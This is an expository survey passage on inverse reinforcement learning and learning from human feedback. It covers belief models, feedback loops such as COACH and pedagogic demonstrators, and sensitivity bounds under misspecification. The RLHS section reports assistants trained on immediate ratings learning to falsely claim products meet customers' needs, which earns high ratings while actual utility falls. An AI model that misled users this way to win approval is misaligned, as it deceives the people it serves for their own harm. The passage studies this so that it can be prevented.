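Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs with features, the higher-level properties that people think about, such as whether code works or contains a security hole. Each feature is present in a piece of behaviour at some strength, and the person attaches a reward to each feature. The true return is each feature's actual strength times its reward, summed over all features. The person's score is calculated the same way, but with the strengths they believe are present.

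A belief model consists of a list of features, the actual strength of each feature in every piece of behaviour, the strength the rater believes each feature has given every observation, and any restrictions on what the rewards could be. Apart from the rewards themselves, this is everything the learner needs to interpret a score.

A simplified version of one of their examples has two features, working code (worth 1) and a security hole (worth −4). The person reads a program that works but has a hole, misses the hole, and gives a score of 1. A learner that knows the person missed it concludes that working code is worth 1 and learns nothing about holes, so it could still end up rewarding them. Then the person reads a second working program, notices its hole, and gives a score of −3. The learner can now infer that a hole is worth −4 and correct the first program's score from 1 to −3, using the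 person's feedback on the second program to improve on their rating of the first.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback determines the return of every piece of behaviour. If the rewards are unrestricted, this happens exactly when the actual feature strengths in every piece of behaviour are a weighted combination of the feature strengths that the person believes are present in some observations. The model can be complete even if the person misreads many programs, but if they never notice a bad feature in any program, the feedback doesn't determine the return of programs that have it.

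Knowledge about the rewards can fill such gaps. In another example, the learner's task is to write stories for a child. It can infer the child's rewards for four story features from scores on four suitable stories. If it is already known that a child who likes either scary stories or moral lessons dislikes the other to the same degree, three stories are enough.

### A model that covers the true one

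Nobody has a complete list of the features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model can be used instead. One belief model covers another, even if their features differ, when for every reward allowed in the second, the first has an allowed reward that gives the same return to every piece of behaviour and the same score to every observation.

Suppose a person thinks only in terms of bugs, each worth −2, and the learner's model separates crashes from memory leaks. The learner's model can assign −2 to each kind, so it covers the person's model if it also correctly represents which crashes and leaks the person notices.

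According to the main theorem, if a model covers the true one and is complete, then any reward in it that reproduces the person's feedback gives the correct return for all behaviour, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true model.

These two requirements are in tension. A model with more features can cover more people, but it is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. In the true model, one crash that the person notices is enough to determine the penalty for every bug. In the learner's model, the crash gives no information about leaks, so the person must also notice a leak at some point.

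Restricting the rewards can reconcile the two. In an example from Lang and Forré, a robot hand should press a button in a two-by-two grid, but the rater watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the rewards for pressing are unrestricted, the learner could add 1 for pressing in one arrangement of hand and button and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image without changing the rater's scores. If the learner assumes that the rater doesn't care which way round the scene is, it must reward both arrangements equally, and the ambiguity disappears. Its model still covers that of a rater who never distinguished the arrangements.

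### Borrowing the features from a neural network

To get a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. They offer this as a sketch and report no experiments. The procedure would be:

1. Run the network on the complete record of some behaviour, and treat its internal activations as the actual feature strengths.
2. Run a second version of the network on what the person saw, and treat its activations as the believed strengths.
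3. Fit one weight for each activation so that the weighted sum of the believed strengths matches the person's scores.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations from the complete record to estimate the true return.

For this to work, the person's features must be weighted sums of the network's activations, and the same sums, applied to the second version's activations, must give the person's beliefs. The first requirement has some support, since researchers have found many human concepts represented this way inside language models and can extract them with a technique called sparse autoencoders. The network must also be capable enough to recognise everything the person cares about, including things the person couldn't check.

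Lang and Forré call the second requirement the most speculative part and suggest three ways to meet it. If the rater lacks information that no amount of intelligence could recover, the learner can use the same network and show it less. This is ordinary preference learning, except that during training the reward model receives only what the rater saw, and afterwards it receives the full record. If the rater also lacks skill, the learner could instruct the network to read like a typical human evaluator, or use a weaker version from earlier in its training.

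The instruction might change what the network writes without changing what it represents. Lang and Forré cite studies in which a model's activations reveal that a statement is false while its output presents it as true. If that happens here, the "believed" strengths would include the security hole that the person missed, and the learner would infer that the person doesn't mind it. An earlier stage of training may also have blind spots, which need not match the person's.

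The proposal also works less well with comparisons than with numerical scores. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and because the activations don't add up to the same total for every input, that constant may become a different amount for each piece of behaviour in step 4. The proposal also assumes that the learner can read the complete record. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in the reward when the learner must itself infer hidden states with a learned model.

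Lang and Forré suggest first testing the method on simulated raters whose features and beliefs the experimenter chooses, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. The experimenter could then vary how much the raters see and check whether the method fails where the theory predicts.

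## When does an estimate depend on itself?

If a learner estimates values from rewards and rewards from values, each estimate depends on itself. This does no harm if the errors shrink with each round of updates. When the reward is fixed, each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most the discount factor γ < 1, so every starting guess leads to the same values. Such an update is called a contraction, and the values it converges to are its fixed point.

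If the update multiplied errors by more than 1, the guesses would move away from the right answer, and if it multiplied them by exactly 1, a wrong guess would never improve. Both problems occur in learning from feedback. An estimate can also depend on itself through people, when their praise, demonstrations or ratings depend on what the learner does or believes.

### Values estimated from values

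In a large problem the learner can't store a separate value for every state, so it describes states by features and learns a weight for each feature. Correcting the value of one state then changes the values of others. Kang gives a two-state example in which this makes the estimates grow without limit.

State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The learner has a single feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so it estimates the two values as θ and 2θ. It only has to set θ to 0. In the data, 99% of the steps start in state 1.

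Suppose θ starts at 1. In state 1, the learner compares its estimate of 1 with the discounted value of the next state, 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and raises θ to close the gap. But raising θ increases the value of state 2 twice as much as the value of state 1, so the gap widens. Steps from state 2 are rare, and they lower θ only slightly because the estimate there is 2 and the target is 1.98. On average, each update adds 0.97 × θ times the learning rate to θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ passes 100 after 50 updates.

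This failure comes from a combination that reinforcement-learning researchers call the deadly triad: values that share features, bootstrapping, and data whose mix of states doesn't match the behaviour the learner is evaluating. If each state had its own number, both estimates would shrink to 0. They would also shrink if the data came from following the transitions, because nearly every step would start in state 2. The estimates grow once more than about 4% of the data comes from state 1.

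Inference from demonstrations can involve the same mismatch. Kang describes a method from Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) that uses no transition model. It uses the recorded steps in which the person took the anchor action to estimate the values that would follow from always taking it. In the bus example, 98% of the recorded replacements are of old engines, but a manager who replaced the engine every period would almost always be replacing a new one. With two states, the learner can store each value separately, but with thousands of states that share features, the estimates are not guaranteed to converge.

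A common remedy in deep reinforcement learning is a target network, a frozen copy of the value estimates. The learner fits the live estimates to targets computed from the copy, then refreshes the copy and repeats, so the targets stay fixed during each fit. But in Kang's example, the best fit to targets computed from θ is 1.94 × θ, so the estimate still nearly doubles at every refresh.

If the updates settle, they reach the same point with or without a target network. Suppose the two states still share a weight, but every step now earns 1, γ is 0.5 and half the data comes from each state. Both true values are then 2. Either method ends at θ = 1.5, which gives values of 1.5 and 3. This is a projected fixed point, meaning that the estimate is the best available fit to its own targets. The best available fit to the true values would instead be 1.2 and 2.4. Kang shows that a unique projected fixed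 point equals the true values only if the features can represent them.

A learner could instead adjust both sides of the Bellman equation at once to minimise the squared difference between them. This runs into the problem with chance that came up with replacement engines. When the data contain one next state per step,

average squared error = (true error)² + γ² × variance of V(next state)

Suppose good and bad engines are equally common and then earn 2 and 0 respectively in the recorded data. With γ = 0.9 and unlimited data, minimising the total squared error over both steps values them at 1.55 and 0.45. Two independent next states from the same starting point would remove this bias, because the learner could multiply two separate errors instead of squaring one, and the effects of chance would average out. But a recorded decision has only one outcome, so Kang and colleagues need a second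 network to estimate the excess.

When the reward is unknown, errors neither grow nor shrink, because the learner can compute a reward to match any set of action values, as with IQ-Learn. At the junction with the coin, the demonstrator's choices show that the path's action value is 2. Suppose the learner's value network wrongly gives the place at the end a value of 5. The learner then infers a reward of 2 − 5 = −3 for walking the path and 5 for the place. If it recomputes the values from these rewards, it gets 2 and 5 again. The rewards and values agree with each other and predict the demonstrator's choices, but the true reward for walking is 0 and the place is worth 2. A small Bellman error is therefore no evidence for a reward that the learner fitted to the same values. To notice the mistake, the learner needs information that doesn't come from its own estimates, such as knowing that walking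 has a reward of 0.

### Praise that depends on the current policy

When a trainer judges a learner's actions by their advantage under its current policy, each label changes the policy, which in turn changes the next label. Suppose an action is worth 5. While the policy is worth 3, the trainer gives the action +2. Once the policy is worth 6, the same action gets −1.

MacGlashan and colleagues, whose dog-training study found that feedback depends on past behaviour, built an algorithm for such labels called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is a policy, and the critic is a value estimate that measures how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH replaces the critic's measurement with the trainer's label. After each action,

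change in policy parameters = learning rate × label × gradient of ln π(a | s)

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes the learner repeat the action more often and criticism makes it repeat the action less often. The learner never estimates a reward or a value.

If the labels equal the current advantages, the average change to the policy is in the direction that improves it fastest, and the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would help. The proof still holds if the trainer subtracts a number other than the policy's value from the action values, as long as that number is the same for every action in a given state. This is useful because the trainer's guess at the policy may be out of date. Suppose the learner chooses equally often between an action worth 5 and one worth 7, so its policy is worth 6, but the trainer still judges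 against a policy worth 3. The labels are then +2 and +4 instead of −1 and +1. Both actions get praise, but the average change to the policy is the same.

This also makes one result in the dog study less of a problem for COACH. People who had watched an alright dog criticised it for repeating its usual first step. An action that the policy always takes has an advantage of exactly 0, so these people seem to have judged the dog by a higher standard than its own behaviour. COACH can tolerate this if they apply the standard consistently. That no longer holds when each label also adjusts earlier actions, because the standards for later states then count for or against the actions that led to those states.

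The version for robots does spread labels in this way, because trainers react late. It applies each label to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before that. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a ball and then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. TAMER, the earlier system, learned three of the behaviours but failed at the two that built on previous training. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so the test shows that the algorithm can work on a real robot but not how well it works for other people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method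 to deep networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

Treating policy-dependent labels as fixed rewards can make a reward model rank actions incorrectly. An action worth 5 may earn +2 early in training, when the policy is worth 3, while an action worth 7 earns only +1 later, when the policy is worth 6. A reward model fitted directly to these labels ranks the worse action higher. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point beyond human feedback to any training signal defined relative to the learner's current competence.

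MacGlashan and colleagues made TAMER unlearn a behaviour by praising it. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, which added up to a large label, and then trained it to drive forward near the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed still, as they wanted, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the small reward as a new measurement of how good staying was, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

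In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for shifting standards in ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn three video games. Similar stretches of behaviour often received very different ratings, especially in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploring at first and later expect results. Their plots don't show when each rating was given, so inattention could explain some of the variation.

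They correct for drift in a person's standard by turning the ratings into preferences, comparing only ratings from the same five seconds, when the standard has had little time to change. Ten ratings give 45 pairs, and small differences count as ties. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these pairs led to better play than models fitted to the raw ratings. In the harder games, combining all the raters' models by vote beat even a reward designed by experts. The short window deals with drift, but if the ratings are advantages, the reward model still learns advantages rather than rewards.

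A learner could also use the labels as rewards in Q-learning. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out that the policy and the rewards then keep changing each other, so they have to converge together. Both converged in a ten-by-ten grid, but the researchers had no proof that they always will.

The same paper finds that COACH ignores the discount factor. This should do no harm when labels are advantages. But if the trainer gives plain rewards, COACH may choose a total reward of 14 that arrives mostly later over an immediate reward of 10, even if the trainer cares little about the future. The variant E-COACH multiplies the label at step t by γ^t. Shah, Halpern and colleagues prove that it converges whether the labels are rewards, advantages or simple marks for correct actions, although for rewards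 and advantages they can't rule out a poor local solution.

### Demonstrators who teach

A demonstrator who knows that the learner is watching may choose actions for what they reveal. The demonstrator then has to predict what the learner will infer, while the learner has to work out what the demonstrator meant to convey. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is a worse mistake to take a teacher's actions literally or to treat someone who is only doing the task as a teacher.

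In their example, a learner knows that the pavement is always allowed and wants to know whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator, who only wants to reach the goal, takes each route half the time. A teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

The two sides can refine their models of each other step by step:

learner's belief in reward r after demonstration d ∝ probability that the demonstrator gives d when r is true

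next demonstrator's probability of giving d when r is true ∝ learner's belief in r after d

Suppose the learner initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. The table shows how the recursion develops, starting from a literal demonstrator.

| Round | Demonstrator walks on the grass when allowed | Learner thinks the grass is forbidden after seeing the pavement route |
|---|---|---|
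| 0 (literal) | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 86% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% |

The recursion settles in this example, and Milli and Dragan cite a proof that it does so for all discrete distributions. The loop is therefore harmless if both sides stop at the same round. If the learner expects a perfect teacher but the demonstrator is literal, the learner can be misled. When the grass is allowed, the demonstrator still takes the pavement half the time, which makes the learner wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden. In the opposite mismatch, a perfect teacher takes the pavement only when the grass is forbidden, but a literal learner is only 67% sure that it is, so its conclusion is correct but too weak.

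Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the learner and the demonstrator share the same payoff, mistaking a literal demonstrator for a teacher never turns out better than mistaking a teacher for a literal demonstrator. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where a literal learner is paired with a literal demonstrator. A literal learner is by definition the best partner for a literal demonstrator, so a learner that expects teaching can't do better with that person. A teacher, also by definition, does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal demonstrator would. The theorem doesn't settle which learner to build, because if everyone taught as the model assumes, a learner that expects teaching would do at least as well as a literal one.

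To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment by Ho and others with 60 online participants. Each participant walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own walks, while the other also earned the points of a later participant who would learn from the demonstration. This teaching group tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped over them. The learners modelled a teacher as someone who collects points but also gets a bonus for every increase in a literal learner's belief in the true reward.

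The teaching-aware learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. Unexpectedly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the teaching-aware learner with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. The teaching-aware learner did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

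Some people in the teaching group hardly taught at all. The teaching model fitted only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model just 70% of the time, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still above the literal learner's nearly unchanged accuracy. This mixture therefore doesn't explain the whole result, and people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

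A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but a learner that used the mixture inferred the reward no better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that improving the predictions can even make the inference worse. Suppose a demonstrator has goal A or goal B, equally likely beforehand, and one ambiguous action occurs in the data three times, once from someone with goal A and twice from people with goal B. If a model gives this action a probability of 1/3 under either goal, the action gives no evidence about the goal. A second model gives it 1/3 under A and 2/3 under B, so the action is correctly treated as evidence for B. The second model predicts the data worse overall because it underestimates how often people with goal B take another action that only they take. This error doesn't affect the inference, since that other action reveals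 goal B whatever its exact probability.

### Ratings of advice before its results are known

A loop can also arise from a rater's expectations. When people rate advice before acting on it, they rate the outcome they expect, and the advice has shaped that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings encourages an assistant to raise expectations instead of improving results. This resembles deceptive inflation, except that the rater is wrong about the future rather than the past.

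Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. An honest assistant will disappoint the customer, who will leave with nothing, while an assistant that claims one of them has 8K will get a high rating and sell a useless television. The rating depends on what Liang and colleagues call the foresight value, which is the average result the customer expects, given their beliefs after the conversation.

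They propose instead using the hindsight value, the average outcome under a world model that doesn't treat the conversation as evidence about the products. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rater judges the service only after that. The conversation still affects the outcome through the customer's decision, as it should, but the assistant's praise for a television doesn't improve the picture in the simulation.

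The researchers also prove that a longer view of the results brings ratings closer to the full consequences. If a rater sees N steps of outcomes, ignoring the rest changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. The limit covers only what lies beyond the horizon, not the simulator's errors in the visible steps. If the simulator wrongly represents a television as having 8K, raters will reward the assistant for recommending it. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant cannot cause such errors through what it tells the customer.

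They tested the method with simulated customers in a marketplace, and then with restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each conversation, the assistant could see the features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when $1,438 was enough scored 0.77. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and the rater, and usually simulated the outcomes too. In the version of RLHS used for the main results, the rater learned only about the chosen item.

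The table gives the marketplace results for the smaller model Llama-2-7B after training with a learned reward and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

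With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell. Even the assistant's own less accurate model brought utility above zero. DPO showed the same pattern, with a utility of −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after hindsight. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised ratings and lowered utility, while hindsight improved utility.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of the marketplace scenarios, with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep the product. The regret rate is the share who wanted to return it.

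| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Actual utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same for both assistants, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. This is strong evidence that people can misjudge advice when they rate it too early. The evidence that real people's ratings would train an assistant to mislead is less direct, because the training feedback came from a language model. In a separate check with 30 people per scenario, the language model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios, which gives some support for using it in place of people. Liang and colleagues also assigned the requirements and could look up whether a product met them, but no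 similar lookup is possible for advice about a career or an illness. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

Seeing the outcome of one choice also doesn't reveal the alternatives. In one failure the paper reports, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. That dishwasher did have adjustable racks, so a rater who learned only about the purchase would have had no reason to complain.

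## How much does an error in an estimated quantity distort the reward?

A learner never has exact action values, transition probabilities or discount factors. The harm depends on how much the errors in its estimates grow or shrink when it uses those estimates to infer the reward, and again when it uses that reward to choose actions.

### Simple bounds

A learner that starts from action values computes each reward by subtracting γ times the expected V* of the next state from Q*. Suppose every estimate of Q* is within e of the truth. The estimates of V* are then within e too, because a maximum, softened or not, can't change by more than the largest change in its inputs. The reward error is therefore at most (1 + γ) × e, which occurs when the estimate of Q* is too high by e and the estimate of the next state's expected value is too low by e, or the reverse.

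In the other direction, a reward error of e at every step adds up to

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

If the estimated reward is off by at most e at each step, a policy's estimated value can be off by up to e/(1 − γ), which is 100e when γ = 0.99. A planner that uses this reward can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ) in value, because the estimate may be too high for the policy it chooses and too low for the best policy.

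An error in Q* can become 199 times larger, the product of the two factors, when the environment changes after the learner infers the reward. If the learner instead plans with the same transitions and discount factor it used to infer the reward, solving for the values returns the original estimates, with their original error of e. For an example of the full factor, suppose an agent moves back and forth between places A and B, and all true rewards are 0. The learner values A at 0.1 and B at −0.1, so it infers rewards of 0.199 for a step from A and −0.199 for a step from B. While the agent alternates, these rewards nearly cancel, and A is still worth 0.1. If the same action later leaves the agent in A, the learner expects 0.199 at every step, for a discounted total of 19.9.

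The table shows how much other errors can change a reward when γ is 0.99 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 100. Each row assumes that the other quantities are exact.

| Error in the estimate | Largest reward error |
|---|---|
| Every Q* within 0.1 | 0.199 |
| Probability of one next state too high by 0.01, and of another too low by 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Discount factor off by 0.01 | 1 |

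In the last two rows, a one-point error can shift a reward by its whole range, because the error multiplies a value that sums rewards over a long future.

### Which mismatches a feedback model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learner with unlimited demonstrations and a wrong feedback model still finds a usable reward. The weaker of their two standards requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

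| Assumed demonstrator | Mismatch tolerated, same optimal policies | Mismatch tolerated, same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; even correct data don't determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann rule on ordinary Q* | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and whose most frequent actions are exactly the best ones | Wrong sharpness only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on entropy only |

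The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates much more error than the assumption of optimality does. However, it does not tolerate even a small bias between equally good options, such as a walker favouring a park gate with two benches over an equally good gate with one.

Wrong sharpness is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred differences by a constant. (At the junction with the coin it did change R, because the coin's reward was fixed in advance. The learner still ranks the coin and the path correctly, but it may misjudge a new option worth something in between.)

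None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model, even by the weaker standard, because they are all invariant to potential shaping, as any model should be if shaping doesn't affect behaviour. But shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only when its formula uses the true discount factor, so a learner with the wrong factor treats some rewards as equivalent when they aren't.

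Errors in the transition model cause a similar problem when the reward may depend on which state follows an action, because choices reveal only the average reward over those states. If the model gives a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning, a reward of 100 for a win and −100 for a loss looks the same as no reward at all. If the true chance is 51%, the ticket is worth an average of 2 under the first reward and still nothing under the second.

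*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition model, no learner of this kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. The paper computes this distance by replacing each reward with its smallest equivalent, scaling both to the same length and halving the gap between them. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor or transition model to give a similar reward.

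Their example for the discount factor has three states: a start, a stop and an end. The person can go straight to the end or detour through the stop. Suppose the direct route earns 1, the leg to the stop earns 0 and the leg from the stop earns 2. The person's discount factor is 0.90, so the detour is worth 1.8 to them, 0.8 more than the direct route. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and under that assumption both rewards in the table fit the person's choices perfectly.

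| Leg to the stop | Leg from the stop | Detour at 0.91 | Detour at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| −89.2 | 100 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

If the learner has found the second reward, it will take the detour, as the person does, while it plans with a discount factor of 0.91. If someone then corrects the discount factor to 0.90, the learner will switch to the direct route.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

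The second reward in the table looks contrived because it offsets a penalty of 89 against a bonus of 100, while the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Such large numbers are needed because the discount error is only 0.01, which must be multiplied by more than 80 to overcome a preference of 0.8. In general, a small mismatch reverses a preference only when very large rewards offset each other. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness is not met if this happens for even one pair of reward functions. They point out that a learner could avoid the problem by considering only likely rewards, such as simple ones, provided that the true reward is among them.

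When the mismatch is large, it can distort the reward even if the rewards involved are ordinary. In another of their examples, a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives -1 for going straight and 2 for either diagonal, so its average is also 1. If the corresponding moves to the left have the negatives of these rewards, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor but opposite behaviour on a dry one.

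A known reward can serve as an anchor and remove most of the ambiguity in these cases. In the bus example, the price of an engine is known, and the inferred reward for running an old engine is −6 + 1.39 + γ × 2.30, where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.95 changes this reward from −2.54 to −2.42, which would hardly matter to the company.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed choice frequencies can lead to large errors in the reward. In the simplest case, a person is nearly indifferent between two options. If one is better by 0.01, they choose it 50.25% of the time, and it would take about 160,000 choices to establish reliably that this is more than half. A reward that ranks the two options in the wrong order is at the largest possible distance from the true reward, although each wrong choice loses only 0.01. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't prevent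 this, because shaping can make a reward as large as required without enlarging the part that affects behaviour.

A more optimistic result comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too have a worst case. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, an almost correct model can produce an error larger than half the greatest possible squared distance between rewards. But the proof has to make the person behave unusually at exactly the angles that happen to be in the data and nowhere near them. Under a smoothness condition that rules this out,

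average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed choice probabilities

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states that the person visits. Reducing it to a quarter halves the bound on the typical error. The constant c measures how strongly choices respond to the reward. When the unknown is the difference in score between two options, c can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. This limit is 0.20 when p is 73% but only 0.01 when p is 99%, so the bound is weak for people who almost always choose the same option.

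The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes the shaped and redistributed rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails, that nobody knows how often the smoothness condition holds, and that the distance between parameters can be misleading, since doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the smoothness condition. But in their experiments on grids and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the reward, whether they simulated the bias or derived it from human demonstrations.

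Larger mismatches matter in ordinary simulations. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed the Boltzmann rule. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study found that reducing the mismatch reduces the error. Better models of people are therefore worth building, even though no theorem guarantees that they will reduce the error in every case.

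### When the learner must infer hidden states

A learner that can't observe the state directly must also estimate it. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how errors in a learned model of the environment affect the learner's beliefs about hidden states, and how errors in those beliefs affect the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner uses its beliefs to average those features over the possible states. The raters choose by the Boltzmann rule, using the averages that a perfect observer with the correct model would calculate. The analysis therefore covers the learner's mistakes about hidden states but not the raters' mistakes.

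At each step the learner predicts the next hidden state from its model and then adjusts the prediction to fit the new observation. The wrong model adds a fresh error every time, and part of the old error carries over. If the fresh error is at most c and the share that carries over is at most α, the average error in the beliefs after t steps is at most

c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

This stays bounded only if α is below 1. In their proof,

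α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ)

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken from two different states, for the pair with the least overlap. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if some pair of states has no possible next states in common. κ_Φ measures the same overlap for the observations that two states produce. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error levels off at 2c. If κ_P drops to 0.65, α rises to 0.875 and the error levels off at 8c.

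This mixing condition requires the environment to keep blurring the differences between states, so that old errors fade. In a corridor where every step has only one possible result, κ_P is 0 and the condition fails. The condition is also harder to meet when observations reveal more about the state, although a learner that sees the state clearly has little to infer. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

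Leaving out constants, their bound on the error in the reward weights has three terms:

√d / (ρ√N) + T × B × ε / √ζ + r × √ζ

- The statistical term depends on the number of comparisons N and the number of features d. The factor ρ reflects how much the least informative choices still reveal.
- The mismatch term depends on ε, the average error in the beliefs along a segment. T is the segment's length and B the largest size of a step's features.
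- The regularisation term comes from a small number ζ that keeps the problem solvable when the segments barely differ in some feature. The weights can't be larger than r.

More preference data shrink only the statistical term. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the other two terms fall with √ε. To halve them, the learner has to cut the error in its beliefs to about a quarter of its current size, which requires a better model of the environment.

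The simulations test each link separately. In one with 20 hidden states and 25 steps, errors in the beliefs rose at first and then levelled off, and their size was proportional to the error in the model. Another simulation learned the model itself from 80,000 recorded sequences. After 20 rounds, the error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for an idealised version with unlimited data. The five environments had passed a screening for the theorem's conditions, so this test can't show how often those conditions hold.

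For the last link, they added belief errors of 5% to 30% directly to the features and fitted rewards to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The reward error fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the belief error was larger. But the distance they plot includes ζ, which increases with the belief error and so accounts for part of that ordering. In ordinary distance, the curves for different belief errors sometimes cross.

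The measured errors also stayed below the theoretical bound, but they could hardly have exceeded it. The limit on the weights alone keeps the measured distance below 4.5, while the last two terms of the full bound come to about 8 even at the smallest belief error. Zolnouri and Cayci describe their constants as conservative, and the bound is more useful for showing which quantities the error depends on than for predicting its size. They also derive a bound on values, with the usual factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it is never tighter than what the limit on the weights already implies.

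### Correcting for first-stage errors

Many methods first estimate choice probabilities and transitions and then calculate everything else from them, so an error in the first stage carries over directly into the result. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to remove most of this error when demonstrators follow the softened model.

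One approach starts from the logarithm of each action's probability, a reward that always fits the behavior but describes only habits. This reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, which shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. The learner can therefore calculate the difference in value between two policies correctly without an anchor, as long as the transitions and the discount factor don't change.

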